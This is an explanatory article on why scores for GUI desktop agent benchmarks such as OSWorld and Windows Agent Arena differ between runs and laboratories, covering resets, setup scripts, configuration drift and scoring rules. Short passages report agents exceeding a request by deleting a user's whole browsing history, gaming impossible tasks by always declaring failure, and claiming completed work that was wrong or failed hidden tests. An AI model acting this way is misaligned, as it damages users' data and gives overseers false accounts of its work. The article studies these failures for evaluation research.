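# Reproducibility of GUI agent evaluations: resets, starting states and configuration drift on the desktop

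## How a GUI agent is tested on a desktop

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Its model takes in an image of the screen and outputs the next action. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

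Unlike a benchmark of exam questions, which needs little more than a file of questions, a desktop benchmark needs a whole computer, with programs, documents, settings and often an internet connection. The agent also changes that computer as it works. The score therefore depends on both the model and the machine. Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and publish different scores because their machines differed, and the scores alone do not show why.

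The test computer is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on another computer. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in a virtual machine does no harm to the real computer, and the laboratory can copy, restore or discard the virtual machine.

### One test from start to finish

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The example here is a task that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used to illustrate its review of the benchmark. A presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, and the instruction is, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

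The test begins with a reset. Before the agent sees anything, the laboratory's software returns the virtual machine to a snapshot, a saved copy of its whole state. This removes leftover state, meaning changes from an earlier task or run that are still present when the next one begins. Suppose the previous agent hid the strip of slide thumbnails at the left of the Impress window. Without a reset, the next agent would have to find the last two slides some other way, and its result would depend on which task came before.

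Two laboratories can both reset correctly and still start from different states, because each restores its own snapshot. OSWorld provides a ready-made machine image, but a laboratory may build its own, which must then match the settings in OSWorld's *Server setup* guide. These include LibreOffice 7.3.7.2, a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, extra fonts for some Impress tasks, and disabled automatic updates and notification pop-ups. Even a careful builder could make a mistake, because the guide starts from Ubuntu 20.04 but then gives desktop installation commands for Ubuntu 22.04.

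A laboratory that rebuilds its image a year later with the latest version of LibreOffice unintentionally changes the test. This is an example of configuration drift, which is unplanned change or divergence in software versions, settings, hardware or websites, between test set-ups or over time. A snapshot preserves only what is inside the machine. About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, by Epoch AI's count, and websites can change even when the snapshot stays the same.

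The baseline is a general-purpose desktop with no presentation on it. A setup script, a short series of commands, turns it into the starting state of one task. The starting state is everything the agent finds when it begins, including files, open windows, settings, accounts and application data. For the slide task, the script has to put the presentation on the machine and open it in Impress.

The same script can produce different starting states on different networks and machines. According to OSWorld's running instructions, some websites may block a laboratory's network address, and Google's security checks can prevent tasks involving Google Drive from starting properly. On a slow machine, the script can finish while Impress is still loading, so the agent first sees a bare desktop.

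**Showing the model the screen.** The harness is the software that sends screenshots and history to the model and turns the model's output into actions. For the slide task, it sends the instruction and a screenshot of the Impress window. The laboratory decides what else to send. Some harnesses add the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen with their names and positions, so the model relies less on the screenshot to work out where to click. Xie and colleagues gave their models the three most recent observations and actions, but another harness might keep the full history.

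The general instructions given with a task also vary. A copy of the OSWorld tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a prompt with advice to copy and paste text the agent might mistype and a rule against asking for confirmation. An agent that tends to ask which slides the user meant will behave differently under that prompt, even though the task's wording is the same.

The model outputs an action, such as a right click on the last thumbnail. In OSWorld, the action is a piece of Python code, which the virtual machine executes as mouse or keyboard input. The harness waits a moment and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a step.

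The wait before the next screenshot is configurable, and OSWorld's example command sets it to 3 seconds. If Impress takes longer than that to insert the copied slide, the screenshot still shows the old presentation, and a model that relies on it will duplicate the slide again. Running many virtual machines on one overloaded computer makes such errors more likely. The amount of work in a step also varies, because a model that writes code can put several clicks, or a loop of them, into a single step.

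The cycle ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of steps the harness allows. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps. According to Epoch AI, the default is 500 in OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks. Duplicating two slides takes few steps if all goes well, but an agent that opens the wrong menu, undoes the mistake and tries again may succeed with a budget of 50 steps and fail with a budget of 15.

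The checker is a program that inspects the machine after the agent stops and determines whether the task was done. For most office tasks, Xie and colleagues have it open the saved file and either compare the file with a correct reference copy or check particular properties. The agent's method does not affect the result, so an agent that used the Duplicate Slide command and one that rewrote the file with a Python script both pass if the final file is correct.

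The new slides have to be in the saved file, but an agent may stop without saving. OSWorld's task format therefore allows commands that run after the agent stops and before the check. In one spreadsheet task in the Hugging Face copy, these commands bring the document's window to the front, wait half a second, press Ctrl+S and wait again. Whether the save works can depend on the default file format. Following the OSWorld guide, the builder sets PowerPoint's .pptx as the default in Impress. On a machine where LibreOffice's own format is still the default, Ctrl+S can bring up a dialog about which format to keep. Nobody is there to answer it, so the file on disk stays unchanged and the checker fails an agent that did the work correctly.

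The laboratory records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure on each task, then averages the scores over all the tasks. Some benchmarks also give fractions for partly finished work. A run is one agent's single attempt at either one task or every task, depending on the context.

OSWorld's results program calculates the success rate over the tasks attempted, so the score depends on how a laboratory treats tasks that never start. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks never start and the agent completes 45. The score is 50% if the laboratory leaves the 10 out and 45% if it counts them as failures. Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests that includes a version of OSWorld, leaves out the tasks that its set-up does not support. Scores may also come from different versions of the benchmark. XLANG's *OSWorld* page announces a major upgrade in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, so two laboratories that report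 "OSWorld" may have used different tasks and different checkers.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness

Someone who asks whether a score is reliable may have any of three questions in mind, and each calls for a different experiment.

An evaluation is repeatable if the same laboratory would get the same score again with the same model, harness and machine. A perfect reset does not guarantee this, because models usually choose their output partly at random. An agent may right-click a thumbnail in one run and use the menu bar in the next, and one route may be more error-prone. Evaluators can account for this by running the test several times and reporting either how much the results vary or a stricter figure such as Pass^k, the estimated probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed.

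A result is reproducible if a second laboratory gets the same result after setting up its own machine from what the first one published. A result can be perfectly repeatable without being reproducible. If Impress always shows the format dialog at one laboratory, the slide task fails there every time, even though it passes every time at another laboratory where the dialog doesn't appear.

Robustness is the agent's ability to complete a task when the setup changes, for example to duplicate the slides in a newer version of Impress, in a smaller window, or with a different desktop theme. Freezing every detail of the machine helps with repeatability and reproducibility, but it doesn't measure robustness, because an agent could score well by learning where a button is on that particular screen.

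The same failure can bear on reproducibility or on robustness. Suppose a second laboratory uses a newer version of LibreOffice and the slide task fails. If the laboratory didn't notice the version change, it has failed to reproduce the test, and its score is misleading. If it changed the version on purpose and kept everything else fixed, the failure is evidence about the agent's robustness, but only once someone has confirmed that the checker accepts a correct answer on the new version.

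### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers had this problem well before anyone tested GUI agents. They test interfaces with scripts that click, type and check whether the expected result appears. Some of these tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the program or the test. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces 235 flaky tests from 62 web and Android projects to their causes. Most of these causes have a clear counterpart in the slide task.

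| Cause of flakiness | Tests, out of 235 | Counterpart in the slide task |
|---|---|---|
| The script acts before something has loaded, appeared or stopped moving | 106 | A screenshot from before the new slide appears |
| A quirk of one platform or version | 34 | A LibreOffice version that reacts differently to a click |
| A layout other than the expected one | 10 | A small window that cuts off the thumbnails |
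| Interference between tests | 12 | A setting that the previous agent changed |
| Other faults in the test script or in its use of the testing tool | 73 | A fault in the setup script or checker |

Romano and colleagues found their examples by searching code changes and closed issue reports for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent". The counts therefore reflect what developers noticed and dealt with, and are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs.

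The 12 cases of interference are order-dependent tests, whose results depend on what an earlier test left behind, often in a data store that nobody cleared. Resetting between tests can prevent this, but a partial reset can also make a test less stable. This happened in RESTMock, an Android project in the collection, when developers began to reset a server's configuration between tests while requests from the previous test were still running. Restoring a whole virtual machine avoids this problem because it replaces running programs as well as files, but the date can still affect results. Another test in the collection failed only on the first two days of a month, and OSWorld has a task about hiring a car "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", so its correct answer depends on when the laboratory runs it.

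Gao, Liang and colleagues (2015) examined which parts of a test's surroundings testers should control, and when, in *Making System User Interactive Tests Repeatable*. In *Quantifying Flakiness and Minimizing Its Effects on Software Testing*, Gao (2017) reported experiments on five Java desktop programs that varied the operating system, the program's starting state, the delay between test actions and the version of Java. With these factors uncontrolled, up to 184 lines of program code ran in some executions of the same tests and not in others, and up to 96% of tests could report a fault where there was none. Gao also explains that testers have to restore configuration files before each test, not just at the start of a session, because tests change these files as they run.

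Gao measures flakiness with entropy, a standard measure of disorder. Run a test several times, put runs with identical output into the same group, and let p be the share of runs in each group. The flakiness is then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four identical runs have an entropy of 0. Four runs that fall into groups of two, one and one have an entropy of 1.04, and four runs that all differ have 1.39, the maximum for four. The value depends on which output the tester compares. If an agent produces the same finished presentation by four different routes, its entropy is 1.39 when the tester compares clicks and 0 when the tester compares files. A benchmark that records only the checker's verdict captures the consistent result but not the variation in routes.

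When a conventional software test script gives a different result, the cause must be the environment, the timing or some random element in the code, because the script makes the same clicks every time. A GUI agent chooses its clicks anew on each run, so a changed result may come from either the machine or the model. A laboratory can separate the two only by holding one of them constant.

GUI agents are now also used to test software, which brings the two lines of work together. In *GUITestScape*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which agents explore 61 Android apps in search of 508 known defects. Citing Romano and colleagues, they point out that whether a defect appears can depend on the app's state at the time. Missing a defect that never appeared is not an error by the agent. They therefore grouped the defects into 82 resettable scenarios, each specifying the app data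 and system settings its defects need, and they restore these conditions before every evaluation. They then give agents 384 navigation tasks that lead towards the defects, starting in different parts of an app and offering more or less guidance. This lets the benchmark test how well agents cope with different routes while keeping the starting state repeatable.

Restoring data and settings deals with leftover state, but a slow device can still show the agent an outdated screen, and the model's own randomness remains. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their results reflect the agent's competence "rather than environmental contingency" is therefore a little too strong.

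## OSWorld: restoring a snapshot and setting up each task

Xie and colleagues wanted OSWorld's tasks to begin in the middle of someone's activity, with programs already open or after a crash, because people often ask for help at those points. Much of each task's starting state is therefore created by a setup script that runs on top of a general-purpose snapshot. The benchmark's 369 tasks start from 302 different states.

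### From the snapshot to the first screenshot

OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* gives `init_state` as the default snapshot for VMware, a program that runs virtual machines on an ordinary computer. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the laboratory instead supplies a machine image's ID, and new virtual machines start from copies of that image.

A VMware snapshot can include programs that were running when the builder saved it. The *OSWorld Setup Tutorial* therefore has the builder start a small server program inside the virtual machine before taking the snapshot. OSWorld controls the machine through this program, so if the builder takes the snapshot before starting it, OSWorld cannot control the machine after a reset.

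OSWorld then carries out the instructions in the task's configuration file, which is a page or two of structured text. The host (the physical computer running the virtual machine) downloads any files the task needs and copies them into the virtual machine. Further commands open documents, resize windows or, in one of Xie and colleagues' examples, move an open presentation to its fifth page.

The tutorial explains the format with a task about a document that contains highlighted words. These are the main parts of its configuration file, in simplified form:

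| Part | Contents for this task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction` | "Please help me remove all highlighted words." | Gives the agent its task |
| `snapshot` | `libreoffice_writer` | Names the saved machine state to restore |
| `config` | Download a phone script for recruiters to the desktop | Sets up the machine before the agent starts |
| `postconfig` | Bring the document's window to the front | Prepares the machine for checking after the agent stops |
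| `result` | The document's location in the virtual machine | Fetches the agent's version |
| `expected` | A link to a correct copy | Fetches the reference version |
| `func` | `check_highlighted_words` | Names the function that decides between 0 and 1 |

The `snapshot` field dates from when a task could name its own prepared machine state, such as one for the word processor LibreOffice Writer. OSWorld's guide to task files now marks the field as deprecated and recommends `config` instead.

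OSWorld runs the entries in the `config` list in order. The tutorial's shortened example only downloads a document. A full version would also need to open it, because the instruction doesn't name a file. Other entries can start a program, run any command, bring a window to the front or pause for a set time. Tasks can use the same kinds of entry in `postconfig`, often to save the agent's work.

For this task, the checking function first compares the agent's document with the reference copy and returns 0 if they do not match. It then searches the agent's document for text highlighted in one exact shade of yellow, returning 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. Both tests examine only the finished document, so they cannot show whether the agent began from the right starting state.

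### Why OSWorld does not store a snapshot for each task

Xie and colleagues set up each task from a configuration file instead of preparing it by hand and saving a separate snapshot, because each snapshot would also store unnecessary information about the machine's hardware state and take up gigabytes. Even at 2 gigabytes each, snapshots of the 302 starting states would need about 600 gigabytes, and every laboratory would have to download them. Configuration files are much smaller and easier to correct, since a maintainer can fix a wrong file path by changing one line without rebuilding a machine.

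The saving makes setup less reliable. A snapshot taken with a document open and the cursor in the right place would restore exactly that state. A list of commands has to recreate the state on every run, and the result can depend on how quickly the machine responds.

### The cursor on line nine

One OSWorld task asks the agent to put a copy of a screenshot file from the desktop "where my cursor is located". The cursor is meant to be on the ninth line of a Writer document, and the setup script moves it there by pressing the down key eight times, with a hundredth of a second between presses.

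As XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains, this works only if Writer has finished loading, the document is open and the cursor is on the first line before the first key press. The original setup could not guarantee that order. Its command for opening files was non-blocking, which means that the script issued the command and went straight on to the next one without waiting for it to finish. On a slow machine, the task could go wrong like this:

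1. OSWorld restores the snapshot, and the desktop appears with no document open.
2. The script issues the command to open the document, and Writer starts loading.
3. The script presses the down key eight times. Writer has no document window yet, so the key presses go to the desktop or some other window and do not move the cursor in the document.
4. Writer finishes loading and shows the document with the cursor on line one.
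5. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It inserts the picture at the cursor, on line one, and saves the document.
6. A checker written for line nine finds the picture in the wrong place and returns 0.

The agent did what the instruction asked. It could not have known about line nine, because nothing in the instruction or on the screen indicated it. The benchmark still counts the result as the agent's failure. Key presses that reach the wrong window do not produce an error message, so the setup appears to have worked, and the results do not distinguish this 0 from any other.

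Someone could trace the mistake afterwards from the screenshots and video that OSWorld keeps of each attempt, but it would be easy to miss. A text cursor is a thin, blinking line, so it may not be visible in a screenshot.

Careful checking before release can also miss this kind of fault. Xie and colleagues had each task tried by two people who had not helped write it, and they spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. A script that fails only when Writer loads slowly can pass all of those checks on a fast computer.

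Setup errors lower the scores of strong agents more than those of weak ones. If errors spoil a random share *f* of the tasks, an agent that would otherwise complete a share *p* of them loses about *p* × *f*. In 2024, the best agent Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of the tasks. If errors spoiled 5% of tasks, an agent at that level would lose about 0.6 percentage points, which few people would notice. An agent capable of 80% would lose 4 points, enough to change its rank among close competitors.

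### What waiting can fix

In its 2025 repairs to the benchmark, XLANG Lab made the file-opening command blocking, so the script now waits for it to finish before continuing. In the cursor task, the key presses should therefore come after the document has opened.

Waiting for the file to open makes the error less likely, but it does not confirm that the cursor is on line nine. A program can be running before its window appears, and the window can appear before the document in it responds to the keyboard. If the command finishes before the document responds, some key presses can still fail to reach it. The document's window may also lack the keyboard focus, for example because a pop-up has opened in front of it.

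Fixed pauses between commands can cover some of these gaps. XLANG Lab had to adjust its pauses repeatedly for different sizes of AWS machine, since a pause that is long enough on one machine may be too short on a smaller or busier one. A program's first launch can be especially slow in the cloud, because AWS may not copy part of a disk image to a new machine until something needs to read it. XLANG Lab found that LibreOffice could take a minute to open for this reason, so a half-second pause like the one in OSWorld's guide to task files would make little difference.

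A safer script would check that setup had worked before starting the agent. For example, it could read the cursor's position after the key presses and continue only if the cursor was on line nine. If the cursor did not get there within a time limit, the harness could record a setup failure and try again. Such checks take more work to write because each program exposes its state differently, and some may not expose the relevant detail at all. But they would keep a slow machine from lowering the agent's score unnoticed.

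A snapshot does not preserve the speed of the host. XLANG Lab used Docker, a system for packaging and running software, to run 8 or even 16 virtual machines on one server. A virtual machine restored from the same snapshot may respond more slowly when it shares the server than when it runs alone.

### Websites, networks and dates

An OSWorld task can depend on things outside the virtual machine. One task opens a blog post in Chrome and asks the agent to save it as a PDF on the desktop, with no margins and the default filename. The post is on the author's website, so restoring the snapshot does not restore the version that the task's designers saw.

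The checker allows for some changes to the page. It makes a new PDF from the same web address and compares that with the agent's file, so a corrected paragraph should appear in both. A new title could still break the task, because Chrome normally bases the default filename on the page's title and the checker looks for a file with the old name. OSWorld's guide rates the chance of a change to this task's surroundings as "medium", on a scale of low, medium and high.

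The blog's server may also block a laboratory's network address. The task file therefore specifies a proxy, an intermediate server that makes the traffic appear to come from another address. According to OSWorld's guide, the internet connection will fail if the laboratory's balance with the proxy service runs out. Two laboratories could therefore restore identical snapshots and still start the task on different screens, one showing the blog post and the other an error page.

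Network problems can affect even tasks that involve no websites, because the setup downloads their files. OSWorld originally kept these files on Google Drive, and according to XLANG Lab, Google sometimes temporarily blocked everyone's downloads after too many requests. A task about a local spreadsheet could then fail before the agent started because the spreadsheet hadn't downloaded.

A task that asks for a booking on a particular day becomes impossible once that day has passed. Setting the virtual machine's clock back does not help, because the booking website uses its own clock and list of available dates. A relative date, as in the car-hire task, largely avoids this problem, but the checker must compute the correct answer on each run.

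### Why the Google Drive tasks resist resetting

Online accounts combine several of these difficulties. For tasks in Thunderbird, an email program, Xie and colleagues created an example account profile, which the setup script places on the machine. Inspect Evals leaves out the Thunderbird tasks because the stored login details are invalid and cause error windows to open, a problem that restoring the profile's files does not fix.

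Eight OSWorld tasks need a working Google account. In one of them, the agent has to take images from documents attached to an email and upload them to a Google Drive folder called `figures`. That folder is on Google's servers, so restoring the virtual machine doesn't delete it. The setup script has to send Google a separate request to delete any existing folder with that name.

If the deletion fails after a successful run, the correct images are still in the folder when the next agent starts. That agent could pass without uploading anything, so leftover state can raise a score as well as lower it. The script also deletes only what its author anticipated, so images that an earlier agent put in the wrong folder stay in the account, where later agents can find them.

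OSWorld's account instructions require each laboratory to register a private Google account. The maintainers do not offer shared test accounts because simultaneous users would interfere with each other's resets and results. One laboratory's script might delete `figures` while another's agent was uploading to it. The same conflict could arise within a single laboratory that ran several Drive tasks at once, because its virtual machines would share one Google account.

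Logging in is another part of the setup that can fail. The script enters the email address and password in Chrome, much as a person would, and Google may then ask for further proof of identity. The instructions describe two forms of this:

- Google may ask for a phone number and a verification code when the network address or device is new. A person has to enter them and then restart the task.
- Google may ask for proof of identity in a way that the test account cannot satisfy, because it has no recovery phone or email address. Someone then has to reset the password on the device that the laboratory used to register the account, and copy the new password into OSWorld's settings.

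The maintainers write that they have no permanent solution, and advise laboratories not to change their network address or device often. Frequent resets make this advice hard to follow, because a new cloud machine may have a new address, and restoring an old snapshot can erase the browser data that helped Google recognise the device. Resets do not erase Google's own record of the logins, so after many of them the account may face a security check that did not appear on the first run, even though the virtual machine is in the same state.

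The eight Google Drive tasks fail without a working Google account, which lowers a laboratory's score. OSWorld's instructions allow laboratories to leave these tasks out, as long as they report whether they used 361 tasks or all 369.

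## Windows Agent Arena: what happens when the machine is not reset

OSWorld restores a snapshot before every task, so an agent's mistakes in one task do not affect the next. Windows Agent Arena, which Microsoft researchers built on OSWorld's framework, lacked that step, according to a team that later revised the benchmark. An agent working through its tasks on one machine would therefore have encountered changes it had made in earlier tasks.

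### 154 tasks on Windows 11

*Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents 154 tasks in everyday Windows programs, including the Edge browser, File Explorer, the code editor VS Code and the media player VLC. The researchers adapted about two thirds of the tasks from OSWorld by changing file paths and translating Linux commands, and wrote the rest from scratch. Their best agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% for a casual Windows user.

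Windows Agent Arena does not include a ready-made Windows machine because licensing restrictions prevented its distribution. Each laboratory instead downloads a trial copy of Windows 11 and runs scripts that turn it into a disk image for the benchmark. Microsoft's *Setting up UFO with Windows Agent Arena (WAA)*, a guide to running another agent on these tasks, calls this the golden image and gives its size as 30 gigabytes. Because each laboratory prepares its own image, configuration drift can begin before any agent runs.

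Running the tasks one after another can take more than a day. Bonatti and colleagues therefore divide them evenly among virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and combine the results. A full run then takes as little as 20 minutes. A laboratory can choose how many machines to use, up to one for each task.

### Did the machine return to its starting state?

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, tested their agent, PC Agent-E, on Windows Agent Arena. They found that the benchmark did not reset the virtual machine between tasks, so changes from one task could affect later ones.

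The original paper is consistent with this finding. Bonatti and colleagues start and stop their cloud machines once per experiment, and an experiment can contain many tasks. The only step they describe before each task is a setup script, and their sample task file has no entry for restoring a snapshot. Microsoft's guide has the user create the golden image during installation, which ensures a clean start only for the first task.

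*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on generating training data for GUI agents, contradicts this, describing each task as having a configuration that "restores a Windows snapshot". The account by He and colleagues is more convincing for the original release, because they had to add the restoration themselves and because their account agrees with the 2024 description.

Other software can run the tasks with a reset before each one. Cua's *Base Images*, the documentation for one such toolkit, describes a read-only golden image with a temporary layer that collects the changes made during a task, so the next task starts clean. Two scores labelled "Windows Agent Arena" may therefore come from different set-ups, one that carries changes over between tasks and one that discards them.

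### Two tasks in VLC

Two of the benchmark's VLC tasks show how skipping a reset could change a score. In one, the agent must hide the toolbar at the bottom of the player, and in the other, it must set the desktop as VLC's recordings folder. In the configuration that Bonatti and colleagues print for the recordings task, the setup script starts VLC and clicks once on the screen, and the checker reads the recordings folder from VLC's saved settings. Neither restores the toolbar or menus.

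An agent can hide the toolbar by setting VLC to start in its minimal view, which also removes the menus. Suppose an agent does this and only knows how to reach VLC's preferences through the Tools menu. It can complete either task on a fresh machine, but if it has already hidden the toolbar, it can't find the menu it needs for the recordings task.

| Arrangement | Toolbar task | Recordings task | Score |
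|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, toolbar task first, no reset | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| One machine, recordings task first, no reset | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| A separate machine for each task | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| One machine, reset between tasks | Pass | Pass | 100% |

The result is repeatable within a laboratory but not reproducible across laboratories. A laboratory that always ran the toolbar task first would get 50% every time, but another with more machines could get 100% from the same agent.

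Using the same task order for every model doesn't make the comparison fair either, because each model leaves the machine in a different state. An agent that can't hide the toolbar fails that task, so the menus stay visible and it passes the recordings task. It scores 50%, the same as the agent that could do both tasks on a fresh machine.

The number of machines affects how often such a pair can interfere. Suppose a laboratory divides *n* tasks evenly and at random among *m* machines, and runs each machine's share in random order. The probability that one particular task comes before another on the same machine is

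$$P = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n/m-1}{n-1}$$

If 154 tasks are split evenly among machines and run in random order, the chance that one particular task runs after another on the same machine is 50% with one machine, about 7% with seven and zero with 154. Using more machines can therefore change a score even though each agent still gets the same tasks and the same time. In the original benchmark, only using a new machine for each task would have avoided the problem completely.

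Leftover state can also complete a task before the agent starts. One VS Code task asks for the Python extension, and another asks for Pylance, a tool for writing Python that is normally installed with that extension. If the Python task comes first and the setup script for the second task doesn't remove Pylance, an agent can pass the second task without doing anything.

These examples show what could have happened, but not how often it did. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrates the mechanism without a GUI or a model, by replaying fixed actions in 200 pairs of runs. In each pair, run A sent a small web service a request to store a value, sometimes after a delay, and run B then set its own value. Run B failed if A's value had replaced B's by the time of scoring.

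When the two runs shared the service's stored data, A changed B's result in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the other 50, B's setup overwrote A's value. A never changed B's result when B ran first, or when the researchers waited for A's write to finish and then restored and checked the data before starting B. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so 150 out of 200 does not estimate how often this happens in real benchmarks. On an unreset Windows machine, though, a setup script may correct a setting too early, as with RESTMock's partial resets, because a download or installation from one task could finish during the next.

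Interference also undermines Pass^k. The measure requires separate attempts, but a laboratory can still calculate it when one attempt changes the next. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and found that eight explicitly described how they reset or deliberately kept state. Only three of the ten gave explicit evidence for counting runs separately. The descriptions of the other seven, including OSWorld, left out part of what the reset covered or how it was verified.

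### The revised benchmark

Yanheng He and colleagues released WindowsAgentArena-V2, which has 141 tasks from the original and restores a snapshot before each one. They also installed some software that certain tasks needed but the original snapshot lacked.

Restoring the snapshot did not guarantee a usable starting state. After the setup script ran, He and colleagues often found unstable network connections, programs that had not started or a machine that responded slowly. They added a check that combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment, and allowed up to three restarts when the starting state was faulty. The share of initialisations that failed fell from 10–30%, depending on the hardware, to below 5%.

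Because the failure rate depends on hardware, two laboratories with the same image could lose very different numbers of tasks. By the same estimate as for OSWorld's setup errors, an agent that would otherwise complete 36% of the tasks loses 3.6 percentage points at a 10% failure rate and 10.8 at 30%. The remaining failures may have causes that a restart cannot remove. If each start failed independently 30% of the time, the chance of four failures in a row would be 0.8%, but a task that needs a website that blocks the laboratory's address would fail all four times.

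The revision changed the scoring too. He and colleagues removed the tasks that were deliberately impossible, because an agent could pass all of them by always declaring failure. They saw the same weakness on OSWorld, where the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed 86.7% of the impossible tasks and 4.4% of the others. They also corrected several checkers, including one that had given full marks to agents that deleted the whole browsing history when the user wanted only the YouTube history removed. They used human evaluators for a few complex tasks.

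PC Agent-E scored 27.9% on the original benchmark and 36.0% on V2. The 8.1-point rise can't be attributed to resetting, because V2 made all of these changes at once. Removing the points for giving up and for deleting too much probably lowered the score, while fixing the missing software and retrying setup probably raised it. By the calculation above, fewer failed starts could account for the whole rise, but there is no evidence that they did.

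PC Agent-E's score rose from 37.5% to 57.9% on coding tasks but fell from 70.6% to 50.0% on Windows system tasks. Resetting could have contributed to both changes, by removing obstacles to the coding tasks and unearned passes on the system tasks, but so could the new checkers. To measure the effect of resetting, a laboratory would have to run V2's tasks in several orders, with restoration on and off and everything else fixed.

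### LegacyWorld and the problem of faulty runs

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 28 Windows workflows, many of them in older business and healthcare programs. Every run gets a new virtual machine based on the same image. The agent's changes go into an overlay, a temporary file that records differences from that image, and the benchmark discards the overlay after checking the result.

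LegacyWorld examines these changes before discarding them, because an agent that fails at a hospital or an accounting office may leave damaged records. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a patient to DSWin, a program for dental practices, but the checker found the wrong insurance number in the database. Another task requires the agent to look up a patient in DSWin, so without a reset, a bad record like this could have still been in the database during a later run.

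Models differ greatly in how often they make such errors. With expert-written instructions, Kimi K2.5 left an invalid state or returned a wrong result in 35.7% of its runs. GPT-5.4 never did, but it completed only 3.6% of the workflows and nearly always failed without changing anything it shouldn't. On a shared machine, Kimi K2.5 would have been far more likely than GPT-5.4 to disturb its own later tasks.

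The connection to a model can fail halfway through a run even on a clean machine. Reintjes and colleagues reran or excluded runs with faults in the infrastructure or the model provider's service. They then counted one run per task for each type of instruction. They kept ordinary failures, including those where the agent ran out of time.

The reason for this rule is clear, since a provider's outage says nothing about whether an agent can use Windows. But the rule can change a score if faults are more common in some runs than in others. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts, and its failed attempts take longer because it gets lost. A fault then interrupts 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded and 20% of those that would have failed. If the laboratory reruns every interrupted attempt until it gets one without a fault, the expected success rate is

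$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} = 54.3\%$$

The agent's score rises by about four points because faults led to more retries after bad starts than after good ones. If its successful attempts were the longer ones, the same rule would lower its score.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. A program might freeze because the server is overloaded, or because the agent opened fifty windows. With 28 workflows, changing one failure to a success raises the score by 3.6 points, so a few doubtful decisions matter. The check in WindowsAgentArena-V2 runs before the agent acts, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot catch a connection that fails ten minutes later. For those cases, a laboratory can classify faults from the logs before looking at the checker's result, and publish how many runs it repeated for each model. It can also report a second score that counts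 every fault as a failure.

### Real computers are never fresh

A person's computer usually has old files, unsaved work and settings that someone changed and forgot. An agent that works only on a restored snapshot may be of little use on such a machine. This is a serious objection to resetting before every task, and several groups have now tested agents without a clean start.

The closest desktop test is *ChainWorld*, by Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four. In one version, the agent receives the tasks one at a time, and each setup script runs on the machine as the previous task left it. Siu and colleagues couldn't join tasks at random, because one task might close a program or delete a file that another needed. They scored each pair in both orders, since some pairs work in only one order. Only 189 of the 361 tasks they considered appear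 in the final chains. Windows Agent Arena's tasks had no such screening, so an arbitrary order could easily contain pairs that Siu and colleagues would have rejected.

GPT-5.5, the best model in their test, completed 63% of the individual tasks and 31% of the whole chains. An agent that completes each task with a probability of 63%, independently of the others, would finish about 40% of two-task chains, 25% of three-task chains and 16% of four-task chains. These average 27%, slightly below the actual result, so the lower completion rate for chains is not evidence that leftover state did any harm. To find the effect of leftover state, Siu and colleagues would have needed to run the same tasks separately on fresh machines.

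*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, but for assistant and coding tasks rather than desktop GUIs. It uses GAIA2, a set of personal-assistant tasks in a simulated phone environment, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in software projects. Each model worked through up to 20 GAIA2 tasks or 40 coding tasks in one session, and also attempted each task in its own fresh session. The researchers repeated each GAIA2 task five times and each coding task three times under both conditions.

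On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points of their fresh-start scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Even where the average hardly moved, the results became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on the coding tasks fell by 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

The models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens. They reused knowledge and scripts from earlier tasks, sometimes including mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks they were doing.

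These figures can't show how much the missing reset changed Windows Agent Arena scores. In *No Reset*, the conversation continues from one task to the next, so the model can remember what it did. For the coding tasks, *No Reset* restored the project's files each time but kept the conversation and the agent's home folder. The Windows problem is almost the reverse, because changes to the machine persist but an agent starts a new task without knowing what caused them, such as why VLC's menus have disappeared.

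*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer in that respect, though it also tests coding and terminal work rather than desktop GUIs. It uses 198 states that earlier agents left on 111 tasks. In every case, the earlier agent had submitted its work as complete, but the work failed hidden tests. A new agent then received the original request and the changed files or machine, but was not told about the earlier attempt.

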